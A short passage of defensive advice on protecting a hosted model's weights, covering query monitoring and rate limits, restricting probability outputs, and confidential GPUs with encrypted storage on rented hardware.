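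Customers of an online service never receive the model's weights, so permuting the channels adds no protection against them. The provider should monitor queries across accounts, limit them, and return probabilities only to customers who need them. If the model runs on rented machines, a confidential GPU and encrypted storage can keep the weights from the company that owns the hardware.
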